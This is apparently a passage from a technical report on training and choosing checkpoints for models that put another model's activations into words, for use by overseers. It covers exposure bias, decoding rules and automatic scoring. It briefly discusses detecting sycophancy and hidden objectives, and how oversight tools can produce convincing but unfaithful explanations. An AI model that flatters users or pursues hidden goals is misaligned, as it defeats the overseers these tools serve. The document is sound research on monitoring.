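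Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see, or that working out each turn afresh may reduce the influence of old answers. Activation oracles and NLA verbalizers write their text without reasoning first, so the results from models without reasoning are probably more relevant to them.

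### When likelihood training avoids the problem

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, disputes the usual diagnosis of exposure bias. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each given the true tokens before it. The loss therefore uses correct prefixes, and a model with enough capacity can match its training data exactly when trained this way. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by a standard other than likelihood that researchers seldom spell out. He suggests treating it with better regularisation, and he sees many of the proposed cures as regularisers already.

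Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out when minimising log loss avoids the quadratic cost. Suppose the source is deterministic and one of the $|\Pi|$ candidate models matches it. After training on $n$ texts, the chosen model falls short of the source by at most

$$8R\cdot\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the most that a whole text can score. If a text is simply right or wrong, $R$ is 1 and length drops out. If every token counts, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. This assumes that the number of candidates doesn't grow with length, which is reasonable for transformers because they use the same weights at every position.

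The proof depends on the first token where the model's text and the reference disagree. The two texts are the same up to that point, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether the prefixes come from the model or the reference. Log loss over whole texts keeps that chance small. The old bound of $\varepsilon T^2$ still holds, but $\varepsilon$ is now much smaller. If 2% of 200-token texts contain an error, the error rate per token is about 0.01%, and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 4 tokens, which is 2% of 200.

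References for the same activation vary, so explanations don't fit the deterministic case. Foster and colleagues prove that when the source's outputs vary in this way and every token counts, the number of training texts needed can grow with the square of the text length. If no single choice affects the rest of the text very much, the number grows only in proportion to length.

The guarantee also weakens when no candidate can match the source. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where log loss selects a model whose squared distance from the source grows in proportion to sequence length, even though another candidate's distance stays small. Any objective that adds up token-by-token losses has this weakness in the worst case. The paper mentions distilling a powerful model into a weaker one as a likely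 cause of such a mismatch. A similar mismatch could arise when a small explainer learns from a frontier model's summaries.

### Neighbouring checkpoints with the same loss

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate a simulated walking robot and saved them frequently. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000-step runs varied widely, even between consecutive updates, so one could not tell from the loss which checkpoints walked well and which fell over.

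Block and colleagues had made the task easy on purpose, with plenty of data and a network able to represent the expert. The swings persisted even with fresh data at every step. They traced them to the random noise in each training update, which barely changes a single prediction but grows as the robot reacts to its own movements. Larger batches and a faster-falling learning rate helped, at a cost in computing time. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

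$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights after each update and $\gamma$ sets how quickly old ones fade. Averaging reduced the swings in every set-up they tried and never hurt performance.

In a smaller test with language, successive checkpoints from training a 270-million-parameter model on children's stories each continued the same opening. Within a few updates, the story changed from a boy and his dog fighting over a ball to the two of them sharing it, while the loss hardly changed. The test measured only how much the texts differed, so it doesn't show that some checkpoints wrote worse stories. It does suggest that developers should read output from the exact checkpoint they plan to use, since a neighboring checkpoint may write something quite different.

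### Unfamiliar inputs

Overseers often use explainers on activations unlike those in training, such as activations from a model with a hidden objective. The closest evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on that domain and four others: IT manuals, law, film subtitles and the Koran. Bilingual raters counted hallucinations, defined as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The rate was 1 to 2% on medical text and 33 to 35% on the other domains.

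One German verse tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The opening "Do not" is a reasonable start to the translation, but the system then completed a sentence from a medicine leaflet.

To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few tokens. After that, the system gave both about the same probability as long as the prefix matched, because its predictions depended more on its own earlier words than on the German source. On medical text, the first few tokens favoured the correct translation much more strongly, so the system seldom began with the wrong words.

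They then fine-tuned the systems with minimum risk training, which has the model write several translations and shifts probability towards those closer to the reference. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. BLEU on medical text barely changed, so a developer who tested only on that familiar text would have seen little benefit. Roughly four-fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can be only part of the cause. The new objective also rewards better translations directly, which may explain some of the reduction.

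### What carries over to explainers

None of these experiments used an explainer model. The bound applies to any system that writes one token at a time, and teacher forcing replaces wrong words with right ones in any such system. But the claim that explainers drift as translation systems do is an inference. The effect could be larger in explainers, because an explainer may have only a single vector to work from, which could be easier to ignore than the whole sentence a translation system can look back at. It could also be smaller, because many explanations are far shorter than the texts that Arora and colleagues studied.

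Even a perfectly trained explainer can also be expected to produce false details in groups. Suppose an activation encodes that the user speaks a Slavic language but not which one. Half the references for such activations read "The user is Russian and types in Cyrillic", and half read "The user is Polish and types in the Latin alphabet". An explainer that matches these references exactly has a loss of 0.69 nats on the nationality and zero on the alphabet, because the preceding reference text determines the alphabet. When it writes freely about a Russian user, half the time it picks "Polish" and then adds the Latin alphabet, making two false claims. If four more details followed from the nationality, it would make six false claims, and the loss would still be 0.69 nats.

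Agreement among the details of one explanation is weak evidence that any of them is true. The explainer was trained on reference explanations whose writers had read the text, so the earlier words in each were good evidence about the later ones. When the explainer generates its own explanation, the earlier words may be guesses, but it relies on them just as much.

### Training on the model's own text

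Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) sets out the procedure for one training text:

1. At each position, the model samples a token from its own prediction.
2. With probability $p$ that token goes into the prefix for the next position. Otherwise the reference token does.
3. The model trains to predict the next reference token from this mixed prefix.

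Training starts with $p$ near 0 and raises it over time. Bengio and colleagues reported gains on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning contest.

In the same year, Ferenc Huszár objected that this breaks the learning framework, as Schmidt notes, because the model that scores best is no longer the one that matches the data. In the Slavic example, at $p=1$ the explainer samples the nationality itself, regardless of which reference it is training on. After it writes "Russian", the reference uses Cyrillic half the time and the Latin alphabet the other half. The explainer scores best by giving each alphabet a probability of 0.5, so half of its finished explanations pair a nationality with the wrong alphabet. At $p=0.5$, a quarter do. With ordinary teacher forcing, it would have learned the pairing perfectly.

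The target in step 3 is the right next word for the reference, but not necessarily for what the model has written. DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011, solves this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would do in each situation the learner reaches. According to Foster and colleagues' summary of the theory, if the expert could recover from any single wrong move with a total loss of at most $\mu$, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to $\mu T$ rather than $T^2$.

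For language models, a stronger teacher model can serve as the expert by supplying next-token probabilities after the student's own words. In *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation*, Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) first checked that a teacher can do this by having it finish outputs that a student had started. This gave better results than letting the student finish them at almost every stage of training. They then trained students on texts by both models, using the student's own texts in half the steps.

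Recent work on distillation both measures the gap and tries to close it. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) took 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens and added up a student's divergence from its teacher, once after the true prefixes and once after the student's own. The gap between the two totals widened with length. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of Arora and colleagues' excess-error measure, with the teacher in place of the stand-in. A developer whose reference summaries came from a language model could measure an explainer the same way if they had access to that model's probabilities.

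A teacher model is less helpful when it assigns low probability to the student's text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) used two large models to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that they kept rating the student's tokens as unlikely without giving much indication of what would have been better. Training on generated prefixes can also do harm. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages one after another from long documents. At the length used in training, training on predicted prefixes gave nearly the same accuracy as teacher forcing, but its accuracy fell faster on longer documents. The proposed explanation is that the right passage was usually so far ahead of the alternatives that a small error in the prefix rarely changed the choice.

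Teacher forcing also remains much cheaper and, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, makes training more stable.

Reinforcement learning scores whole texts that the model has written, as in the second stage of NLA training, and needs no teacher. A teacher that had read the original text would train the explainer to guess, because it would correct "Polish" to "Russian" even where the activation doesn't distinguish them. The NLA reward instead depends on whether the text helps to rebuild the activation, so a detail that the activation doesn't contain should add little to the reward.

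### When to expect a large effect

Exposure bias can't affect a one-token answer, because the explainer has written nothing before it. Teacher-forced loss can still mislead a developer choosing a checkpoint for yes/no questions, but for other reasons. Exposure bias should also matter little for an answer of a few words, such as the secret word in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. It is a much greater risk for the several paragraphs that an NLA verbalizer writes, especially after the warm start, when the verbalizer has trained only on prefixes it didn't write.

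Among long explanations, the effect should be largest when the activation is unlike the training data and when later claims depend on earlier ones. An error is less likely to spread through a list of separate observations than through a story about who the user is and what they want. The effect should also grow when there is a large gap in ability between the explainer and the source of its references, or when the activation leaves the first specific claim nearly a guess. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds a student's exposure bias using its errors on the teacher's prefixes plus a quadratic term, but the proof assumes that those prefixes cover the ones the student reaches, which may not hold for unfamiliar activations.

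A developer can test for this effect by adapting the prefix swap from He and colleagues. Each checkpoint writes the second half of an explanation twice, once after the first half of the reference explanation and once after its own first half. A grader with the source text then counts the false claims in each second half. A checkpoint that does well after the reference but badly after its own text has a problem that its loss does not measure. The test should include activations from outside the training distribution, because Wang and Sennrich's systems appeared almost free of hallucinations on medical text but hallucinated on text from other domains.

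## How decoding changes the text a checkpoint produces

A checkpoint needs a decoding rule, the procedure that turns its probabilities into tokens, to produce text. The quality of that text depends on both the checkpoint and the rule, and the GPT-2 measurements by Arora and colleagues showed that the choice of rule matters a good deal. The rule has no effect on the NLL, which is a property of the checkpoint alone.

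### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search is an approximate way to find the most probable whole text. At each step, it extends each of several partial texts with every possible token, then keeps the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam width, and a width of one gives greedy decoding.

Other rules draw tokens at random. Plain sampling uses the model's probabilities as they are, while temperature reshapes them first. If $u_i$ is the raw score (logit) that the model gives token $i$, a temperature of $\tau$ gives

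$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the distribution more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling (top-p) keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

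Suppose an explainer has written "The user is" and considers five next tokens, one of them nonsense:

| Rule | Russian | Polish | Ukrainian | Czech | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
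| Nucleus, $p=0.8$ | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference token is "Russian", it adds 0.92 nats to the loss whichever decoding rule the developer uses. But depending on the rule, the explainer writes "Russian" between 30% and 100% of the time, and the nonsense word up to 11% of the time.

Discarding unlikely tokens helps because likelihood training, which minimises forward KL, leaves some probability on bad tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero probability under the true distribution.

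### Why the most probable text is often bad

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran the classic study of decoding, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens under different decoding rules. They then measured the perplexity of each continuation under the same model and counted how many continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

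| Source of the text | Perplexity of the text | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, $k=40$, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus, $p=0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

All the machine-written rows come from the same set of weights. Text from plain sampling rarely repeated itself but became incoherent, and one sample contained a made-up word, "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird. Nucleus sampling came closest to human text on perplexity and scored best on a measure combining human ratings with diversity.

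Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is less probable than the model's most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. Another reason is that the most probable text can differ from a typical one. Suppose a source writes 100 words, each independently having a 0.9 chance of being predictable and a 0.1 chance of being informative. A typical text contains about ten informative words. The most probable text contains none, although the source would write it only about once in 38,000 attempts. A perfect model of this source has the lowest possible NLL, but with greedy decoding it would produce that uninformative text every time.

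Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that a translation model's most probable German output was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. They could search exactly because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, even though it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences.

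A decent model can give the empty translation more probability than any full translation, because the probability of a full one is split among so many alternatives. A 40-token translation with a geometric mean probability of 0.75 per token has a total probability of about 1 in 100,000. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000, exact search will choose it. Plain sampling would produce it about once in 10,000 attempts, and reserving that much probability for it adds only 0.0001 nats per text to the loss.

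Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of repetitive or empty text in the training data can make a model's most probable output degenerate, even without any modelling error. They found such outputs in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. When they fixed the length of the output, the most probable texts were more fluent and stayed closer to the topic.

### Two checkpoints that swap places

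Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective itself, because likelihood training pays little attention to which token ranks first. Their alternative adds a penalty for giving probability to a set $C$ of unwanted tokens:

$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $C$ contains the other tokens that have already appeared in the context, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version has the model write its own continuation and penalises repeated phrases in it.

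"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" compares models trained on Wikipedia, using the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity for each. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's text were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Training with both of the paper's unlikelihood penalties, which discourage repetition, cut this to 5.8%, while perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text in 41 of 50 comparisons using beam search. A developer choosing the lowest perplexity would have kept the ordinary model. The conflict was sharper with fine-tuned GPT-2. Likelihood training gave a perplexity of 15.82 with 46.0% repeats, and unlikelihood training gave 18.49 with 4.2%.

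Much of this advantage depends on the decoding rule. With nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, the ordinary Wikipedia model repeated only 1.5% of its four-word sequences. The model trained with both penalties repeated 0.07%, which is less than people repeat in their own writing.

The order can also reverse. In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised randomly chosen tokens in the model's own text. Two of the resulting models swapped places:

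| Share of tokens penalised | Perplexity | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.52 | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 26.63 | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The first model has the better perplexity. Judged by repetition alone, it is the right choice for greedy decoding but the wrong one for beam search. The two models were trained with different settings and are not neighbouring checkpoints of one run, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary checkpoint selection would go wrong like this.

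### Repetition loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less of a problem as models and their training data improved, but it returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. A small model trained on a larger model's reasoning looped in 30%, while the larger model looped in only 4%.

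Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the student still wrote longer responses than its teacher. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it leaves the underlying learning errors in place. On an artificial path-finding task, the trained model's responses at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

Counting exact repeats can miss repetition that is reworded. In a small test described in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.2 never looped word for word, but 13 of 18 responses reached the length limit while rephrasing the same step. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models start repeating ideas before they repeat the wording.

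Nucleus sampling kept GPT-2 out of loops, but it can also trap a model in one. Each repetition tends to make the next more likely. Once the repeated token's probability reaches 0.9, nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ discards every alternative. The loop is then locked at that position, meaning the model can't leave it there. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the context of 11 open models. With nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, 71–100% of the passages were locked at every position for the last ten repetitions. Plain sampling never locked any. If the temperature is also lowered to 0.7, nucleus sampling can lock a position where the token's original probability was only about 0.82.

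That figure is for software that applies temperature before it discards tokens. Some programs do this by default, but others, including llama.cpp, discard tokens first. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed how much the order can matter. With temperature applied first, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by nucleus sampling from 2 to about 90,000. Coding agents using nucleus sampling at temperature 2 fixed none of 100 software issues, while agents using top-nσ, a rule that keeps the same tokens at any temperature, fixed 46 to 62. At temperature 1, though, most rules did about equally well, so the exact rule may not matter much for an explainer sampled at that setting.

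Penalties on repeated text have side effects and do not always prevent loops. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong repetition penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at one coding task run to the length limit with deteriorating syntax. In the agent tests of *DeLoop* (2026), loop rates stayed above 60% with either a repetition penalty or a temperature of 0.7, but fell to 6.1% with retraining.

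Activation oracles and NLA verbalizers write much shorter texts, so they have less room to fall into loops. Repetition penalties could still degrade their output, since a good explanation may need to name the same person or language several times.

### Yes/no answers that hide a signal

Decoding can hide information even in a one-word answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from that model's activations. The oracle's written answers had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an ROC AUC of 0.83.

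ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and 0.30 on two sycophantic responses, and 0.20 and 0.10 on two honest ones. It answers "No" every time and is right half the time, but its AUC is 1. Answering "Yes" whenever the probability exceeds 0.25 would get all four right.

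The real oracle had a similar bias. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question, and they think this bias largely explains why earlier tests found near-chance performance. AUC changed less than accuracy when they reworded the question.

An overseer who reads only the written answer doesn't benefit from the higher AUC. To use the hidden signal, the developer has to build a cut-off into the tool and set it using labelled examples. They should then compare checkpoints at that cut-off, because a high AUC doesn't guarantee that one fixed cut-off will work on new kinds of text.

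### Agreement among samples

Sampling also gives a rough measure of an explainer's confidence. On the secret-word task, single answers from Bauer and colleagues' oracle were right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the items remained, with 94.3% of the answers correct.

Out of 100 items, the filter leaves about 18 right answers and one wrong one, while single answers would give about 47 right and 53 wrong. The filter suits an auditor who will act on each answer, but not a monitor that has to cover every item. It doesn't work with greedy decoding, because all ten answers would be identical.

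Consensus works better for some checkpoints than for others. Suppose two invented checkpoints, I and J, each choose the right word on half the items under greedy decoding. Checkpoint I gives its chosen word a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, while checkpoint J gives its chosen word 0.9 either way. With the eight-of-ten rule, about 94% of I's answers are correct but only 50% of J's, because J's samples agree just as often when its chosen word is wrong. If the correct word gets half of the remaining probability whenever a checkpoint is wrong, the loss is 0.75 for I and 1.55 for J. In this example, the better checkpoint has the lower loss, although both have the same greedy accuracy.

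Longer explanations rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones make the same claim. Machine translation has an older method for this, minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) explains that it favours a translation from a cluster of similar candidates, which excludes oddities such as the empty translation. Either method would accept a wrong explanation if the explainer kept giving it.

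### Why the most probable explanation may be generic

The most probable explanation may also tend to be vague. Nobody appears to have tested this by changing the decoding rule of a trained explainer, but there are two reasons to expect it.

Pipis and colleagues prove a result that would apply when an explainer can't distinguish between several specific answers. Suppose the reference is one generic answer with probability $p$, and otherwise is whichever of $n$ equally common specific answers is true. The explainer with the best likelihood assigns probability $p$ to the generic answer and $(1-p)/n$ to each specific one. Greedy decoding produces the generic answer whenever $p > (1-p)/n$.

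If 30% of references read "The user is not a native English speaker" and the rest are split evenly among five specific languages, an explainer that matches these frequencies gives each language a probability of 14%. Greedy decoding then always produces the generic answer. Plain sampling produces the generic answer 30% of the time, the right language 14% of the time and a wrong language 56% of the time. An overseer is probably better off with the generic answer here, because the explainer has no information about which language is correct.

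The second reason is more worrying, because the explainer may have the specific information and still not write it. Suppose an explainer gives 70% probability to explanations that call the user Russian, split evenly among ten wordings, and 15% to the stock sentence "The user is asking a question." Each Russian wording has only 7%, so an exact search for the most probable text would return the stock sentence. Greedy decoding might not, since it chooses one token at a time and several of the Russian wordings may start the same way. Sampling several explanations and grouping them by meaning would usually recover the claim that the user is Russian.

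In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) turned documents into vectors that a language model could put into words, then shortened the vectors. The label for one encyclopedia article changed from "Citric acid cycle metabolism" to "Cellular respiration", and very short vectors produced generic names that the model would have given anyway. This suggests that a weak signal leads to generic text, but they varied the vector rather than the decoding rule, and their system doesn't explain activations. For activation oracles, training data may matter more than decoding. Bauer and colleagues suspect that earlier oracles were vague partly because their training questions were often hard to answer from the activations.

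Testing how decoding affects a checkpoint's explanations would take little work. A developer could have one checkpoint explain the same activations with greedy decoding and with sampling, then have a grader count the specific claims and check how many are true.

### Choosing a checkpoint with its decoding rule

Developers should compare checkpoints using the decoding rule that overseers will use, including the temperature, any cut-offs or penalties, the length limit and the software that applies them. If overseers will sample, the test should draw several explanations per activation and look at how much they vary. Greedy decoding makes tests easier to repeat because it usually gives the same text each time, but it doesn't show this variation. If the finished tool will filter by agreement, developers should compare how many items each checkpoint answers and how often those answers are right.

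If the decoding rule is undecided, the developer should test each checkpoint with each candidate rule and choose the best pair. In Welleck and colleagues' side experiment, someone who picked a model using greedy decoding and then switched to beam search would have gotten 14.6% repeats when 8.0% was available.

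## Where automatic text scores and human judges disagree

Comparing checkpoints by the text they write requires a way to grade that text. Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers in machine translation and text generation have spent two decades looking for automatic substitutes. The early ones were formulas that compare a text with a reference, and more recent ones are language models. Researchers have checked many of these substitutes against human ratings, and the formulas often match poorly, particularly for explanations.

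### Scores that compare wording

BLEU, from 2002, counts how many of a text's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) also appear in the reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share for runs of length $n$, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty BP lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of similar scores. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

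Suppose the reference is "The user is a native Russian speaker writing in English", and two explainers write:

| Explanation | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Right language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is a native Polish speaker writing in English | 0.66 | 0.90 | No |
| Russian is probably this person's first language | 0 | 0.12 | Yes |

The wrong explanation shares nine of its ten words and three of its seven four-word sequences with the reference. The right one shares only "Russian" and "is", and no two-word sequences, so its BLEU score is zero. Both scores have the same weakness as likelihood in the four-token example, because the nationality counts as one word among many.

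BERTScore is designed to compare meanings instead. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The score is the average similarity between each word and its closest match in the other text. This should raise the paraphrase's score, but it may barely lower the score of the text with the wrong nationality, since "Russian" and "Polish" appear in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors. If that pair had a similarity of 0.8 and the other nine words matched perfectly, the average would be 0.98.

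### How closely these scores follow human ratings

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on 2,460 descriptions of hotels and restaurants from three text-generation systems. Three crowdworkers rated each description for informativeness, naturalness and quality. No metric had a moderate correlation with the ratings across systems and datasets. The highest positive correlation, 0.33, came from counting words, and the best overlap score, a version of BLEU that uses single words, reached 0.30. When comparing two descriptions, with ties allowed, the metrics ordered them as the raters did 31 to 50% of the time, compared with 25 to 45% for random scores.

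Automatic scores agree better with human judges when averaged over many texts. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. He called a correlation of 0.85 or more high and one of 0.70 to 0.85 medium, following a medical standard for deciding when a lab measurement can stand in for patients' health. Correlations mostly reached these levels in comparisons of whole translation systems, but were poor for individual texts and for text generation outside translation.

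Even for whole systems, the correlation with human judgments varied from year to year, ranging from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.90 in 2013 in an annual competition for translating news between English and German. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, which is the comparison closest to oversight. Reiter rated all of that paper's correlations low or negative.

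Some of the high correlations between automatic scores and human ratings depend on one or two very bad systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) looked at 22 English-to-German translation systems from the 2019 competition. Removing two outliers lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.92 to −0.01 for a metric called YiSi-2, and from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU.

Mathur and colleagues also compared systems in pairs, which is closer to choosing between checkpoints. Gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, the size that published papers typically report, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Adding more metrics gives limited protection, because when any one of the five metrics they compared made a wrong decision, the other four made the same one more than half the time.

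### Scores for explanations

Explanations appear to be harder to score automatically than translations. For *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect each other's probability. Other people then rated the explanations for informativeness and clarity. BERTScore and a related metric, BLEURT, matched the ratings more closely than BLEU and ROUGE did.

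The raters often disagreed with each other. Even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the explanations that divided the raters, agreement was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) is a larger study that used machine-written text. Four models answered questions about images and explained their answers, and people rated 3,566 of the explanations. Of the ten metrics tested, BERTScore correlated best with the ratings, at 0.29. On questions about film scenes, which often call for guesses about what people are thinking, BLEU's correlation was below 0.04 and not statistically significant. Kayser and colleagues suggest that there are more ways to explain the same thing in those scenes. There are probably also many ways to explain the same activation.

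They still chose their own training settings using automatic scores because human ratings for every setting would have cost too much, and a developer choosing among fifty checkpoints has the same problem.

Automatic text scores may mostly measure how well a text reads. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise.

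### A case where perplexity worked

Perplexity closely tracked human judgement in one study. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, that differed in number of layers, architecture and length of training. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this score when people chatted freely with the bots, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversations.

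*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) objected that the free conversations were held by company employees who knew which bot they were talking to. This can't explain the equally strong correlation on the fixed conversations.

However, every version in the comparison decoded replies the same way, drawing 20 at a temperature of 0.88 and keeping the most probable. Tuning the decoding and adding a filter raised the score from 72% to 79% without affecting perplexity. Chat also has a looser standard than explanation, since many different replies can be sensible and specific, while an explanation has to be true of one particular activation.

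### Range restriction

The versions of Meena differed far more from each other than neighbouring checkpoints do. This matters because a correlation shrinks when the items under comparison become more alike, an effect known as range restriction. If the correlation over the full range is $r$, the correlation in a narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the metric's standard deviation in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation in the full one. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout. Meena's 93% corresponds to a correlation of 0.96, ignoring the sign. The table shows what would happen to it among more similar models. The last column also assumes bell-shaped distributions.

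| Spread of perplexity, compared with the full set | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.96 | 91% |
| Half | 0.88 | 84% |
| A fifth | 0.59 | 70% |
| A tenth | 0.34 | 61% |
| A twentieth | 0.18 | 56% |

If the spread were a twentieth as large, perplexity would do only slightly better than a coin toss. Results for real checkpoints could be better, because checkpoints from one run share an architecture and training data, which may reduce the scatter. They could also be worse, as they were for Block and colleagues' walking robots.

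Small differences in human ratings can be unreliable too. Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated their lowest-perplexity model seven times on the fixed conversations, and its scores had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A single evaluation of that size couldn't reliably separate two checkpoints that were one point apart.

Mathur and colleagues found that correlations between metric scores and human ratings were very unstable when calculated over a few similar systems. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for those ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues attributed some of the instability to small samples rather than to faults in the metrics.

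Novikova and colleagues found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between overlap scores and human ratings for individual descriptions that raters considered uninformative, but at most 0.2 for average and good ones. An overlap score might therefore help a developer notice a broken checkpoint, but it would help little in choosing between two good ones.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

All these studies treat human ratings as the standard, but raters can also be wrong. A fluent explanation can be plausible (it convinces the reader) without being faithful (true of the model it describes), and a rater who sees only the text cannot tell whether it is faithful.

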